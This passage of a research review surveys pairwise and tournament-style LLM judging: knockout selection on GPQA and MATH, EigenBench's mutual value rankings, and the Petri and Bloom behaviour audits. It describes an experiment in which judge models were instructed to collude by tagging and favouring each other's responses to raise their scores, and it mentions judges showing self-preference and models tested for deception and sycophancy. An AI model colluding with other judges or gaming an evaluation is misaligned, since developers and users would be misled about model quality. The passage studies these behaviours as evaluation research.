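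| Candidates | Rounds | Chance that the winner is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 38% |
| 4 | 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 3 | 58% |
| 16 | 4 | 68% |
| 64 | 6 | 84% |
| 256 | 8 | 93% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 97% |

A correct answer that met only wrong ones would win all four rounds 24% of the time (0.7^4). The tournament picks a correct answer much more often than that because about five of the 16 candidates are correct, so if one loses, another can still win.

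Progress slows once nearly all the remaining answers are correct. Each extra round then multiplies the chance of a wrong winner by about 2(1 - c), which is 0.6 here, so doubling the number of candidates removes only about 40% of the remaining failures.

The alternative is to ask the judge about each pair several times and follow the majority. If the judge's errors are independent, the majority of nine calls is right 90% of the time when c = 0.7, and a tournament of 16 then produces a correct winner 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues also prove a simpler limit for N candidates and K calls per match, in which log2(N) is rounded up:

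chance of failure ≤ (1 - p)^N + log2(N) × e^(-2K(c - 0.5)²).

This guarantees that failures fall exponentially as N and K grow, but it is very conservative. For the same 95%, it requires 56 calls per match instead of nine.

### One persuasive wrong answer

These guarantees assume that the model has some chance of producing a correct answer, and that the judge does better than a coin flip on every possible pair of a correct and a wrong answer to the problem. The second assumption is demanding because high average accuracy doesn't satisfy it. A judge that is right 60% of the time on a benchmark might be right 80% of the time on half the problems and 40% on the rest. On a problem with c = 0.4, four rounds would reduce a correct share of 30% to 16%, so adding candidates makes the result worse.

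Adding candidates can lower the chance of a correct winner if the judge favours even one wrong answer over the correct one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, 20% of candidates give the correct answer A, 20% give a wrong answer B and 60% give a wrong answer C. The judge picks A over C 90% of the time but A over B only 40% of the time, and it chooses between B and C at random. When the same calculation is applied to all three answers, the chance of a correct winner rises from 20% with one candidate to 63% with 64, because A usually beats C. By then few C answers remain, and A's losses to B outweigh its gains from C. The chance drops to 61% with 128 candidates and keeps falling towards zero as the field grows.

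A large round robin would pick A here, because A wins 72% of its comparisons with random candidates while B wins 52%. But in another of their examples, the round robin picks B, a wrong answer. A beats both wrong answers 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C again makes up 60% of candidates, so B has the highest average win rate, at 72% against A's 58%. A large enough knockout would pick A, since A wins most of its matches against each wrong answer.

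### Tests on science and maths questions

Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 1,400 questions from the broader MMLU-Pro, and 500 maths problems from the MATH benchmark. The same models wrote the answers and judged them. The judge could declare a tie, so the comparisons were not strict forced choices. In the main experiments, each match used two or four judge calls, split evenly between the two presentation orders, and a random draw settled matches without a majority.

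On GPQA, a mix of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B went from 45% correct with one candidate to 55% with 64. On the "diamond" subset of GPQA, the reasoning model QwQ-32B went from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates. These results come from single runs without error bars, on models that are now old, but accuracy rose with the number of candidates for every model tested on GPQA.

Majority voting, the usual alternative, picks the most common final answer. It fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, however many answers the model writes. A knockout can still find the right answer in such cases. For every option except Llama 3.1 alone, the knockout was more accurate than voting with the same number of candidates. The knockout needs extra calls for its matches, but with the mixed models, a knockout between eight candidates, which took 36 calls in total, did better than voting with 64.

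The accuracy gains came mostly from problems that met the assumptions. Chen and colleagues used the matches to estimate how often the judge picked correct answers over wrong ones on each problem. They then ran new tournaments on the problems where this rate was above one half and the candidates included both right and wrong answers. On these problems, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. It didn't reach 100%, partly because a problem with an estimate above one half may have a lower true rate, either overall or for some pairs of answers. Developers can't select problems this way in practice because the estimate requires an answer key.

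Results also varied by subject. On MMLU-Pro's engineering questions, accuracy grew well with more candidates for both models and the mix. In philosophy, Llama 3.1 gained more than the other model or the mix. Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge can compare two chains of reasoning step by step, but that comparison helps little if the model lacks the knowledge a question requires.

More calls per pair hardly helped once they had covered both presentation orders and, in the mix, both models. The researchers had set the judge to answer with little randomness, so it mostly gave the same answer each time. It is therefore hard to get the gain from a majority of nine independent calls with only one model.

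A round robin among 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons, while a knockout takes 15. When tested, the round robin did slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others. Four or five random opponents per candidate were enough to match the full round robin.

### Choosing among eight answers

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used a judge trained for forced choices. The judge reasons at length about two responses before it picks one. In training, it received a reward of 1 for picking the right response and -1 for picking the other. Its researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight answers to each MATH problem, then ran a knockout of seven matches:

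| Method | Problems answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote among the eight answers | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scores | 88.5% |
| 7B judge, one call per match | 88.2% |
| 7B judge, eight calls per match | 88.7% |
| 32B judge, one call per match | 90.0% |
| 32B judge, eight calls per match | 90.4% |
| Perfect choice | 91.7% |

On the other 8.3% of problems, none of the eight answers was correct, so no judge could have scored above 91.7%. Majority voting scored only 4.9 points below that limit. The 32B judge with eight calls recovered 3.6 of those points (73%), and the 7B judge recovered 1.9 (39%).

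The 7B judge reportedly beat all the comparison methods, but it needed eight calls per match. Even with eight calls, it led the 72B scoring model by only 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. The larger judge, a 32B reasoning model, has a more convincing lead. But it may be better at maths than the 7B model that wrote the answers, and could pick winners by solving the problems itself. The comparison doesn't include the judge's own answers, so it doesn't separate skill at comparing from skill at maths.

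A round robin with Elo ratings takes 28 comparisons instead of the knockout's seven, but it improved the 32B judge's result only slightly on this task. The result rose from 90.0% to 90.3% with one call per comparison, and from 90.4% to 90.5% with eight.

The same judge did worse on harder questions. With 32 candidates per question and one call per match, its winners were correct 89.8% of the time on MATH but only 61.1% on GPQA. In separate tests on single pairs, it picked the right response 94.3% of the time on MATH and 67.4% on GPQA.

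### Why right-or-wrong tasks demand less of transitivity

The recursion doesn't require the judge to be transitive, only to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If 5 of 16 answers are correct, 55 of the 120 pairs contain one of each. In the other 65, the judge's choice doesn't affect whether the winner is correct.

Cycles within a class are therefore harmless. If the judge prefers wrong answer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, any correct answer that later meets the survivor still has the same minimum chance of beating it. A judge that always picks correct answers over wrong ones can't produce a cycle containing both, because somewhere in the cycle a wrong answer would have to beat a correct one. If the judge sometimes errs, mixed cycles can occur, but c already accounts for those errors.

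*Joint Consistency* (2026) describes a knockout tournament that only pairs candidates with different final answers, since a match between two solutions with the same answer, such as 240, can't change the tournament's final answer.

Knockout tournaments also tolerate bad luck in the draw. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), an LLM compares two maths solutions on several aspects, and the solution that wins on most of them wins the match. The paper notes that a strong candidate can go out early in a difficult match, but reports that this was rarely a problem. One would expect this when several candidates are correct.

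### When quality is a matter of degree

A knockout is much less reliable when only one output counts as the best than when several are correct. Suppose a judge picks the better output two-thirds of the time. If 30% of answers to a maths problem are correct, a tournament of 16 produces a correct winner 61% of the time. If one essay is slightly better than 15 equally good rivals, it has to win four matches, and its chance of doing so is (2/3)^4, or 20%. Each doubling of the field adds another match, so the best essay is less likely to win in a larger field.

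*Random Knockout Tournaments* (Adler, Cao and colleagues, 2016) studies the general case where matches follow the Bradley-Terry model. It proves that the strongest player's chance of winning the tournament is at least its share of the total strength. It also gives an upper limit, which for a full bracket is the player's average chance of beating a random opponent, raised to the power of the number of rounds. If 16 outputs are evenly spaced and the judge orders neighbours correctly 60% of the time, the best output's chance of winning is between 33% and 66%. It may therefore lose the tournament more often than it wins, although the winner will usually be another good output.

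Cycles now matter as well. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and prefers all three to D. The first-round draw then decides everything:

| Plays D in the first round | Other match | Final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B beats C | A beats B |
| B | C beats A | B beats C |
| C | A beats B | C beats A |

Whichever output draws D wins the tournament. This wouldn't matter if A, B and C were all correct answers to a maths problem, but if they are three essays of different quality, the tournament picks one at random.

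Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, used a knockout to grade on a scale. The judge gives both answers in a match a score, the higher score goes through, and each answer's final grade is the average of its scores from all its matches. This is closer to scoring side by side than to a forced choice. They compared the grades with those of human experts on university exam answers and on translations. The table gives Pearson correlations, which run from -1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The knockout figures average both presentation orders:

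| Judge | Exam questions, separate scores | Exam questions, knockout | Translations, separate scores | Translations, knockout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The knockout also did better when Sandan and colleagues compared grades for whole exams. They report an average gain of 0.07, although the gains in their nine published pairs of figures average 0.06. Part of the gain may come from averaging more scores rather than from the tournament itself. Each match produces two scores in each order, so an answer gets almost four scores on average, compared with one in separate scoring. Averaging several noisy scores usually brings the result closer to the experts' grades, and the experiment didn't test separate scoring with four scores per answer.

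The best judge of translations was the 70B model scoring each one separately, and it did clearly worse in the knockout. Sandan and colleagues suspect that translations are easy enough for a large model to grade one at a time, so a second translation only adds noise. Exam answers that survived the first round had more accurate grades than those eliminated, which they attribute to the extra comparisons. But the survivors are also the answers the judge scored higher, so the two groups differ in more than the number of comparisons. For translations, the eliminated ones mostly had the more accurate grades.

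Proofs are harder to judge than numerical answers because a proof can be mostly right and still have a gap. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), the model ProofGrader scored each proof separately and picked better ones than either a knockout or a round robin did, for every number of candidates tested. Both tournaments still picked proofs that were clearly better than the average candidate. The researchers conclude that a strong scoring model with enough context matters more than repeated comparisons.

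### When one winner is not enough

Some tasks need a ranking even though answers are either right or wrong. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a method that generates many programs for each International Olympiad in Informatics problem and groups those that behave alike. Picking a single winner isn't enough, because the method has to decide which groups to submit first. It compares one program from each group with a fixed number of random opponents in forced choices, then submits the groups with the most wins first.

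*OpenDeepThink* (2026) similarly compares each candidate program with four random others, but allows ties and fits a Bradley-Terry model. The model adjusts for the strength of each program's opponents, since three wins against strong opponents should count for more than three against weak ones. The method then uses the ranking to choose which programs to revise for the next round.

*Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) ranks chat models by running a separate knockout tournament for every prompt in a benchmark. All the models' responses to the prompt compete in a new random bracket, and a Bradley-Terry fit to the matches from all the tournaments produces the ranking. One bracket gives little information about the models that lose early, but over hundreds of prompts each model meets many different opponents.

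With 19 models and 500 prompts, running a knockout tournament on each prompt takes 18 × 500 = 9,000 matches. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline takes 9,500, and a round robin takes 85,500. A model that always loses plays only once per prompt, while a winner can play up to five times, so Arena-Lite collects the most data about the strongest models.

Son and colleagues tested it on 19 leading models of the time, with prompts from an earlier version of Arena-Hard and GPT-4-0314 as the baseline. The table shows Spearman's rho with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, as the median of 500 trials:

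| Judge | Prompts | Fixed baseline | Arena-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 500 | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 500 | 0.756 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 500 | 0.592 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 500 | 0.089 | -0.124 |

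The baseline was slightly ahead of Arena-Lite with GPT-4o at 250 prompts and with the two smallest judges, although Son and colleagues describe Arena-Lite as consistently more reliable. Those two judges were too weak to be useful under either method. With GPT-4o and 500 prompts, Arena-Lite's lead of 0.006 amounts to three or four swaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. Its lead was larger with the 7B and 8B judges.

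The experiment used only one baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of judge, so a better baseline might have closed the gap. Son and colleagues also ran simulations, in which the tournament had a larger advantage. However, their published formula multiplies a model's true chance of winning by the judge's accuracy. With two equal models and a 90% accurate judge, each model would win 45% of matches, leaving 10% without a winner.

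They also studied how to add one new model to an existing leaderboard. A method similar to binary search in a search tree was less reliable than comparing the new model with the leaderboard's top model.

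## Models judging each other's behaviour and values

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models on traits like kindness, which have no answer key, by having the models judge each other's responses against a written set of values called a constitution. Each model's score reflects how well the group as a whole judges its responses to fit the constitution, and the judgments of higher-scoring models count for more.

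The researchers wrote constitutions for kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, which holds that all life has value apart from its usefulness to people. The kindness constitution has eight criteria, such as preferring the response that "seems motivated by actual caring rather than performative concern".

### From scenarios to comparisons

Each comparison has four steps:

1. Two models respond to the same scenario, usually a question from the online forum r/AskReddit. They don't see the constitution or know that another model will judge them.
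2. A judging model reads the constitution and writes a reflection on each response separately.
3. The judge reads both responses with its reflections and picks the first, the second or a tie. It gives a separate verdict on each criterion and doesn't know which models wrote the responses.
4. The judge repeats the comparison with the responses in the other order. If it picks opposite winners, both verdicts become ties. If it picks a winner in one order and a tie in the other, both verdicts stand.

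EigenBench therefore doesn't use forced choices. In an example from their conference slides, Chang and colleagues asked how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 joked that humans would trip over their own shoelaces, while Grok 4 wrote that extinction isn't inevitable. The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, preferred Grok's response as more compassionate. Neither response helped or harmed anyone, so the judge was mainly comparing their tone.

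In the sampling method that the paper describes in full, the software divides the responses to each scenario into groups and randomly picks a judge for each group. The judge compares every pair in its group, which may include its own response. With eight models in groups of four, the judges compare 12 of the 28 possible pairs for each scenario.

In EigenBench's largest run, 37 models produced about 140,000 comparisons. That is fewer than six on average for each combination of a judge and a pair of models, so EigenBench estimates each judge's preferences with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. This method places all the candidates on a single scale for each judge, so it can't represent a judge whose preferences form a cycle.

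Different judges can have different scales. The fit gives each candidate a list of numbers, called its disposition, and each judge a list of weights, called its lens. Suppose A's disposition is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). Leaving ties aside, a judge with the lens (1, 0) considers only the first number and picks A 73% of the time, while a judge with the lens (0, 1) picks B 73% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the numbers, so they don't have to match any particular criterion.

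### A ranking of three models

The fitted model then gives the probability that each judge would pick each candidate's response as the best of the whole group. Chang and colleagues call this the judge's trust in the candidate. Here is an invented example with three models and no ties:

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
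| C | 10% | 60% | 30% |

If all three judges had equal weight, B would come first with an average of 43.3%, ahead of A with 40% and C with 16.7%. EigenBench then uses these averages as the judges' new weights and calculates the scores again. A's second score is

0.400 × 50% + 0.433 × 60% + 0.167 × 10% = 47.7%.

The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing:

| Round | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
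| Equal weights | 40.0% | 43.3% | 16.7% |
| Second round | 47.7% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| Third round | 48.6% | 38.8% | 12.7% |
| Final scores | 48.9% | 38.6% | 12.5% |

A now comes first because B's strongest supporter, C, has lost most of its influence. The final scores are the principal eigenvector of the trust table, which is where EigenBench gets its name. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, similarly gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages.

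A's score of 48.9% is also the share of the time it would serve as judge in the long run if each judge chose the author of the best response as the next judge. EigenBench converts these shares to an Elo scale on which an average share is 1500. A would get 1566, B 1526 and C 1330.

### Should high scorers have more say?

The ranking in this example is only better than the equal-weight ranking if A and B are better judges than C. Chang and colleagues say their method rests on a key premise that models which behave more in line with the constitution are also better at judging whether others do. They add in a footnote that this probably depends on the trait. Kind models may be better at judging kindness, but plainspoken models may not be better at judging plainspokenness. Levine, one of the paper's authors, states the premise without this qualification in the talk *Measuring AI Values* (2026).

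*Notes on EigenBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a counterexample that it describes as speculation. An overly compliant judge may overstate how compliant another model is, while a more sophisticated judge with normal compliance could easily spot the trait. The general point is sound, because having a trait doesn't necessarily make a model good at recognising it.

ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard based on EigenBench, also covers traits such as sarcasm and misalignment. Under EigenBench's original premise, the most misaligned model would have the most say about what counts as misaligned. ValueArena's documentation describes a different rule, in which a judge gains trust by agreeing with the fitted ranking when another judge disagrees.

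The published scores suggest that the weighting made little difference. On kindness, the eight models in the main experiment ranged from 1435 (Llama 4 Maverick) to 1551 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The top judge therefore had about twice the weight of the bottom one, but only about 10% of the total weight shifted between judges compared with equal weighting. Chang and colleagues don't report a ranking with equal weights, but it would probably look much the same. Their tests therefore provide evidence about pooling many judges' opinions, but very little about the premise.

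Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, weight each judge by an estimated sensitivity, without assuming that models that perform well also judge well. If two candidates differ by one point on the ranking model's scale, a judge with sensitivity 2 picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, and a judge with sensitivity 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. The fitted ranking therefore relies less on judges whose choices look random. They report that their rankings agree better with human preferences than rankings that weight judges equally. They also warn that sensitivity is relative to the fitted ranking and doesn't measure whether a judge is correct.

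### The check against GPQA

Chang and colleagues also tested whether their method could recover a known ranking. They took 15 models and 448 questions from GPQA, the science benchmark from the tournament experiments, and dropped the constitution. Each model answered the multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D. A judge then saw a question and two models' answers, and picked one. If the answers matched, the result was a tie. The judges never saw the correct answers.

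The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.77 with the models' actual GPQA scores, so 12 of the 105 pairs of models were in the wrong order. A random ranking would do this well about once in 200,000 tries.

Most of this success came from separating strong models from weak ones. The nine best models all ranked above the six worst, and only one pair among the worst six was reversed. Among the best nine, 11 of 36 pairs were reversed, which gives a tau of 0.39. Kimi K2 had the third-highest GPQA score, 75.8%, but ranked eighth, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash with 62.1%.

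A judge that sees two answer letters will mostly pick the one it would have chosen. The trust table therefore measures how often models agree on answers, and models that know more science agree more often because they tend to choose the right letter. If many models make the same mistake, the method counts it as correct. Counting how often each model gives the most common answer might work just as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

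The weights again varied little, from 4.8% to 7.6%, where an equal share would be 6.7%. Only 4.5% of the total weight moved. The premise is also much easier to accept here than for kindness, since a model that can answer a question can usually also recognise the right letter.

### Agreement with people

Seven people, including some of the paper's authors, also compared responses on the eight kindness criteria, each judging about 50 scenarios. Chang and colleagues calculated how each person would divide their trust among the eight models and did the same for each model's judgments. For each pairing of a person and a model, they then added up the differences. The total is zero if the two judges divide their trust identically and two if they trust entirely different models.

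Chang and colleagues report an average distance of 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, and conclude that models approximate human judgments about as closely as people approximate each other. But their average for people includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without these zeros, the average rises to 0.366, so the models were closer to people than people were to each other.

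This doesn't mean that the models judged kindness well. Suppose one person divides their trust 60% to 40% between two models and another divides it 40% to 60%. The distance between them is 0.4, but a judge with no opinion, who splits 50% to 50%, is only 0.2 from each of them. The people's results were also noisy, because 50 scenarios are few for ranking eight models, and this noise pushes them apart. A more direct test would count how often a person and a model choose the same response from the same pair.

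Chang and colleagues also tested models whose disposition was known. They used a constitution for being loving and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the original, one with the constitution in its prompt and one fine-tuned on it. The original scored 1426, the lowest of six models, while the other two scored 1579 and 1573. So EigenBench can detect a deliberate change in character, though this is much easier than ranking models that all try to be kind.

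The EigenBench scores differed from the models' ratings of themselves. When the researchers asked each model to rate its own kindness from 1 to 7, Grok 4 gave itself a 7 but came sixth of eight in EigenBench. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating, 6.13, and came third.

### Other scenarios and other models

The kindness scores changed when Chang and colleagues replaced the Reddit questions with AIRiskDilemmas, a set of moral dilemmas for AI systems, or with opening messages from OpenAssistant, a collection of chatbot conversations:

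| Scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 1567 | 1530 | 1478 | 1468 | 1419 |
| AIRiskDilemmas | 1543 | 1538 | 1433 | 1493 | 1468 |
| OpenAssistant | 1568 | 1460 | 1403 | 1559 | 1448 |

The paper describes the scores as relatively consistent. Gemini came first on all three sets, but three of the ten pairs of models rank in the opposite order on OpenAssistant and Reddit. Grok moves from fourth on Reddit to second on OpenAssistant, almost level with Gemini. A claim that one model is kinder than another should therefore specify the type of scenario.

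The wording of the constitution mattered less. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles, and the standard deviation of the scores across versions was at most 16 points. No model appeared to benefit from having written the constitution. But these five models are only 24 points apart in the main conservatism ranking, so a change of 16 points could easily alter their order.

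Adding models to the group can also change the order of those already in it. In a group of four, Grok 4 was 19 points ahead of GPT-4.1 on kindness. After two Claude models joined, it was nine points behind. These shifts are small, but each new model is also a new judge.

More data reduces random error but not these changes. When Chang and colleagues compared scores from separate halves or smaller portions of the data on 37 models, the differences shrank roughly with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many comparisons would about halve the random variation.

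### Judges who collude

A developer could try to raise its models' scores by training them to recognise and favour each other's responses. To imitate this, Chang and colleagues told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to put the word "plebeian" in their responses and to prefer any response that contained it. They added up to five of these colluders to a group of three honest models.

The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The honest models' scores hardly changed relative to each other, and Levine presents this as evidence that the method resists coordinated gaming. But a developer who wants to top a leaderboard only needs to raise its own score, which the colluders did. The colluders sometimes ignored their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful prompt, the colluders would dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

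Levine also argues that the weighting reduces the influence of models that disagree with the consensus. It can do the opposite. Suppose there are three honest models and two colluders. The honest judges find all five equally good and so give the colluders 40% of their trust, while the colluders give 90% of theirs to themselves and each other. With equal weights, the colluders get (3 × 40% + 2 × 90%) / 5, or 60% of the total. With EigenBench's weights, their share c has to satisfy

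c = 0.4 × (1 - c) + 0.9 × c,

which gives 80%. A minority of colluders can therefore gain from the weighting if their responses are as good as everyone else's. If the honest judges disliked the colluders' responses and gave them only 1% of their trust, the weighting would reduce the colluders' share from 37% to 9%.

### Judges who share a bias

Judges can make the same mistake without colluding, because language models learn from similar texts and often from each other's outputs. For example, they may all mistake a warm, flowery style for kindness. Every judge would then reward that style, and the models that use it would get more weight. According to ValueArena's list of caveats, unreliable judges lose weight, but "systematic agreement across the pool still shows up as 'truth'". Larger samples would make the biased result look more certain without correcting it.

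The defence relies partly on the comparison with people, which is too indirect to rule out a shared bias. EigenBench can also give people a fixed share of the total weight. In the three-model example, suppose people receive 30% of the weight and divide their trust 20% to A, 60% to B and 20% to C. The final scores become 40% for A, 45% for B and 15% for C, so B moves back into first place.

Chang and colleagues tried this with six models and two people. With no weight on human judgments, the models' scores generally fell between those implied by the two people's judgments. This is mildly reassuring, but two people are a small sample. Developers who use human judgments as an anchor also have to collect new ones for each new constitution, and people can share biases too.

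### Scoring single transcripts

Most automated tests of AI behaviour score one conversation at a time. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) uses one model to test another in a realistic scenario and a third to score the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. In a pilot with 14 models and 111 scenarios, Anthropic used five judges and found slight evidence that some favoured models from their own family. Anthropic advises users to calibrate the judge against transcripts they have reviewed themselves. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that an independent nonprofit has since taken over Petri's development.

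Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a related tool, measures one behaviour at a time, such as sycophancy. It generates scenarios for that behaviour, scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and reports the share that score at least 7. A pairwise ranking can't provide this kind of absolute figure. Petri and Bloom also try to provoke bad behaviour, while EigenBench averages over mostly ordinary questions.

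Gupta and colleagues compared the judgments of 11 models with their own labels on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the labels, with a Spearman's rho of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Because there were only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.74 to 0.93 and 0.57 to 0.86. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes, which probably improved their agreement.

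The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each. As in Landesberg's experiment, the overall correlation can be high even when agreement within each group is much weaker. Opus's scores matched the human labels best at the very low and very high ends, so Opus can probably recognise blatant sycophancy, but its ability to rank two mildly sycophantic replies is much less certain.

In nine of ten cases, Bloom also distinguished a model instructed to have a quirk from the same model without that instruction. In the tenth, the quirk was self-promotion, and the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. Like EigenBench's test with the loving constitution, these results show that the method can detect large differences.

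Scores can also depend on which model wrote the response. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) compared model and human scores for sycophancy in advice about romantic relationships. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judges, both matched the human scores more closely on GPT-5 Mini's responses than on Gemini 3 Flash's. The paper reads GPT-5 Mini's result as a sign of self-preference, but self-preference should make a judge's scores for its own responses more favourable than the human scores, not closer to them.

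### Pairwise judgments of behaviour in 2026

More recent studies have compared pairs of responses directly. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), which has the most discouraging results for LLM judges, measured how closely they agreed with people about replies to hateful messages. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best results for replies to the same message were 0.245 for coherence, 0.159 for aggressiveness and 0.035 for suitability. If both answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.245 means agreement on only 62% of pairs. The three kappas are the best from 144 configurations, so a configuration chosen in advance would usually do worse.

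Agreement between LLM judges tends to look higher when ties are excluded. In *MindTailor* (2026), three judge models compared replies meant to give emotional support. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of pairs when ties counted, and on 82% to 91% of pairs where neither declared a tie. Excluding ties leaves out many of the pairs on which a forced choice would be hardest.

Ties were especially common for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three models assessed 14,201 pairs of responses. Their agreement on which response validated the user more had a kappa of 0.29 to 0.41, and each model found no difference in 40% to 46% of pairs.

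EigenBench reports cycle rates from a small forced-choice test with five older models as judges. With the separate reflections, the share of cyclic triplets fell from 5–15% to 3–6%, and the average share of pairs on which a judge contradicted itself when the order changed fell from 32% to 21%.

These two improvements are linked. The test checks for a cycle using three comparisons, with A shown before B, B before C, and C before A. A judge that always picks the first response would produce a cycle every time, so part of the measured cycle rate is due to position bias.

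A low cycle rate per triplet can still produce cycles in many sets of responses. Eight responses form 56 triplets, so a rate of 3% to 6% means two or three cycles in a typical set. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four models judged eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triplets were cyclic, but 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one cycle.

The cycle rate is also a poor way to choose a judge. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compared models' choices with those of teachers who had picked the easier of two texts for students. Gemma 3 4B produced far more cycles than GPT-5.4 nano, but its agreement with the teachers' ranking wasn't significantly lower.

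## Whether evidence from reasoning tasks carries over to behaviour

A developer who wants to rank responses by honesty or kindness can't test a judge against an answer key. The usual substitute is an argument by analogy: the judge compares well on problems with known answers, so it should also compare behaviour well. The experiments so far differ in how much they can add to this argument, mainly because their outside standards differ:

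| Case | Judges | What they compared | Outside standard | How pairs were chosen | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marcoci and colleagues | Online workers and experts in reasoning | Explanations of answers | Known solutions | Every pair, then an AVL tree on the same judgments | Workers chose the more accurate answer 62% of the time, experts 74% |
| Chen, Pan and colleagues | LLMs | Answers to science and maths questions | Answer key | Random knockout | 45% correct with one candidate, 55% with 64 (GPQA, mixed models) |
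| Yang, Chen and colleagues | Lawyers | Legal drafts by an LLM | Intended level of quality | Every pair of three drafts | Better draft chosen 67% of the time, largely because of length |
| Qin, Jagerman and colleagues | LLMs | Search results | Human relevance ratings | Every pair, heapsort or sliding passes | Heapsort lost one to three points on average |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | LLMs | Summaries and stories | Human ratings | Merge sort with several candidate orders | Rho of 0.17 to 0.64 for coherence |
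| Xu, Ruis and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Responses from 20 chat models | Human votes | Every pair, or opponents of similar strength | Rho of 0.85 for every pair, 0.96 with length control |
| Chang, Piff and colleagues (EigenBench) | LLMs judging each other | Responses to everyday questions, judged for kindness and other values | Seven people for kindness, GPQA scores for the method | Random groups | Tau of 0.77 with GPQA scores |

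Only the first two rows use correct answers as the standard. EigenBench is the only row about behaviour, and its most precise check used science questions instead of judgments of kindness.

### The argument in four premises

In their conference paper, Marcoci and colleagues concluded that forced choices could be adapted to topics with no correct solution. To reach behaviour from there, the argument needs four premises:

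1. On problems with known answers, judges pick the better-supported answer more often than chance.
2. They do this through a general skill at comparing quality.
3. Judging behaviour uses the same skill.
4. Errors and cycles in judgments of behaviour are similar enough to those on reasoning tasks for the same shortcut to work.

Premise 1 has good support as a statement about averages. Premise 2 is one explanation for it, but the raters may instead have solved the problems themselves and voted for the matching answer, or followed cues such as length that happened to correlate with right answers. A general skill should also give fairly even results, yet the novices' accuracy ranged from 36% to 98% across problems that all had known answers.

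Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 3. A judge might compare behaviour well on most pairs but produce cycles whenever two values conflict, and a comparison tree can't detect those cycles.

Marcoci and colleagues tested their tree with human judges, while most developers would use an LLM. An LLM might agree with people about arguments and still judge kindness poorly, so developers need separate evidence that the results carry over from people to LLMs and from reasoning to behaviour.

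### From human raters to LLM judges

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* tests the step from people to LLMs. Its researchers took 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics, with 13,952 pairs that crowd workers had already compared. For each pair, a worker had said which argument was better, or that they were equal, on three dimensions:

- **Logic:** whether the premises support the conclusion.
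- **Rhetoric:** whether the argument would persuade its audience.
- **Dialectic:** whether it helps to resolve the disagreement.

Twelve openly available models with 7 to 104 billion parameters then answered the same questions. The best was Llama 70B with three example judgments in its prompt:

| | Logic | Rhetoric | Dialectic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B, agreement with workers | 53.0% | 52.8% | 53.0% |
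| Always answering "A" | 48.3% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Random answers | 35.6% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Llama 70B, rho with the workers' ranking | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

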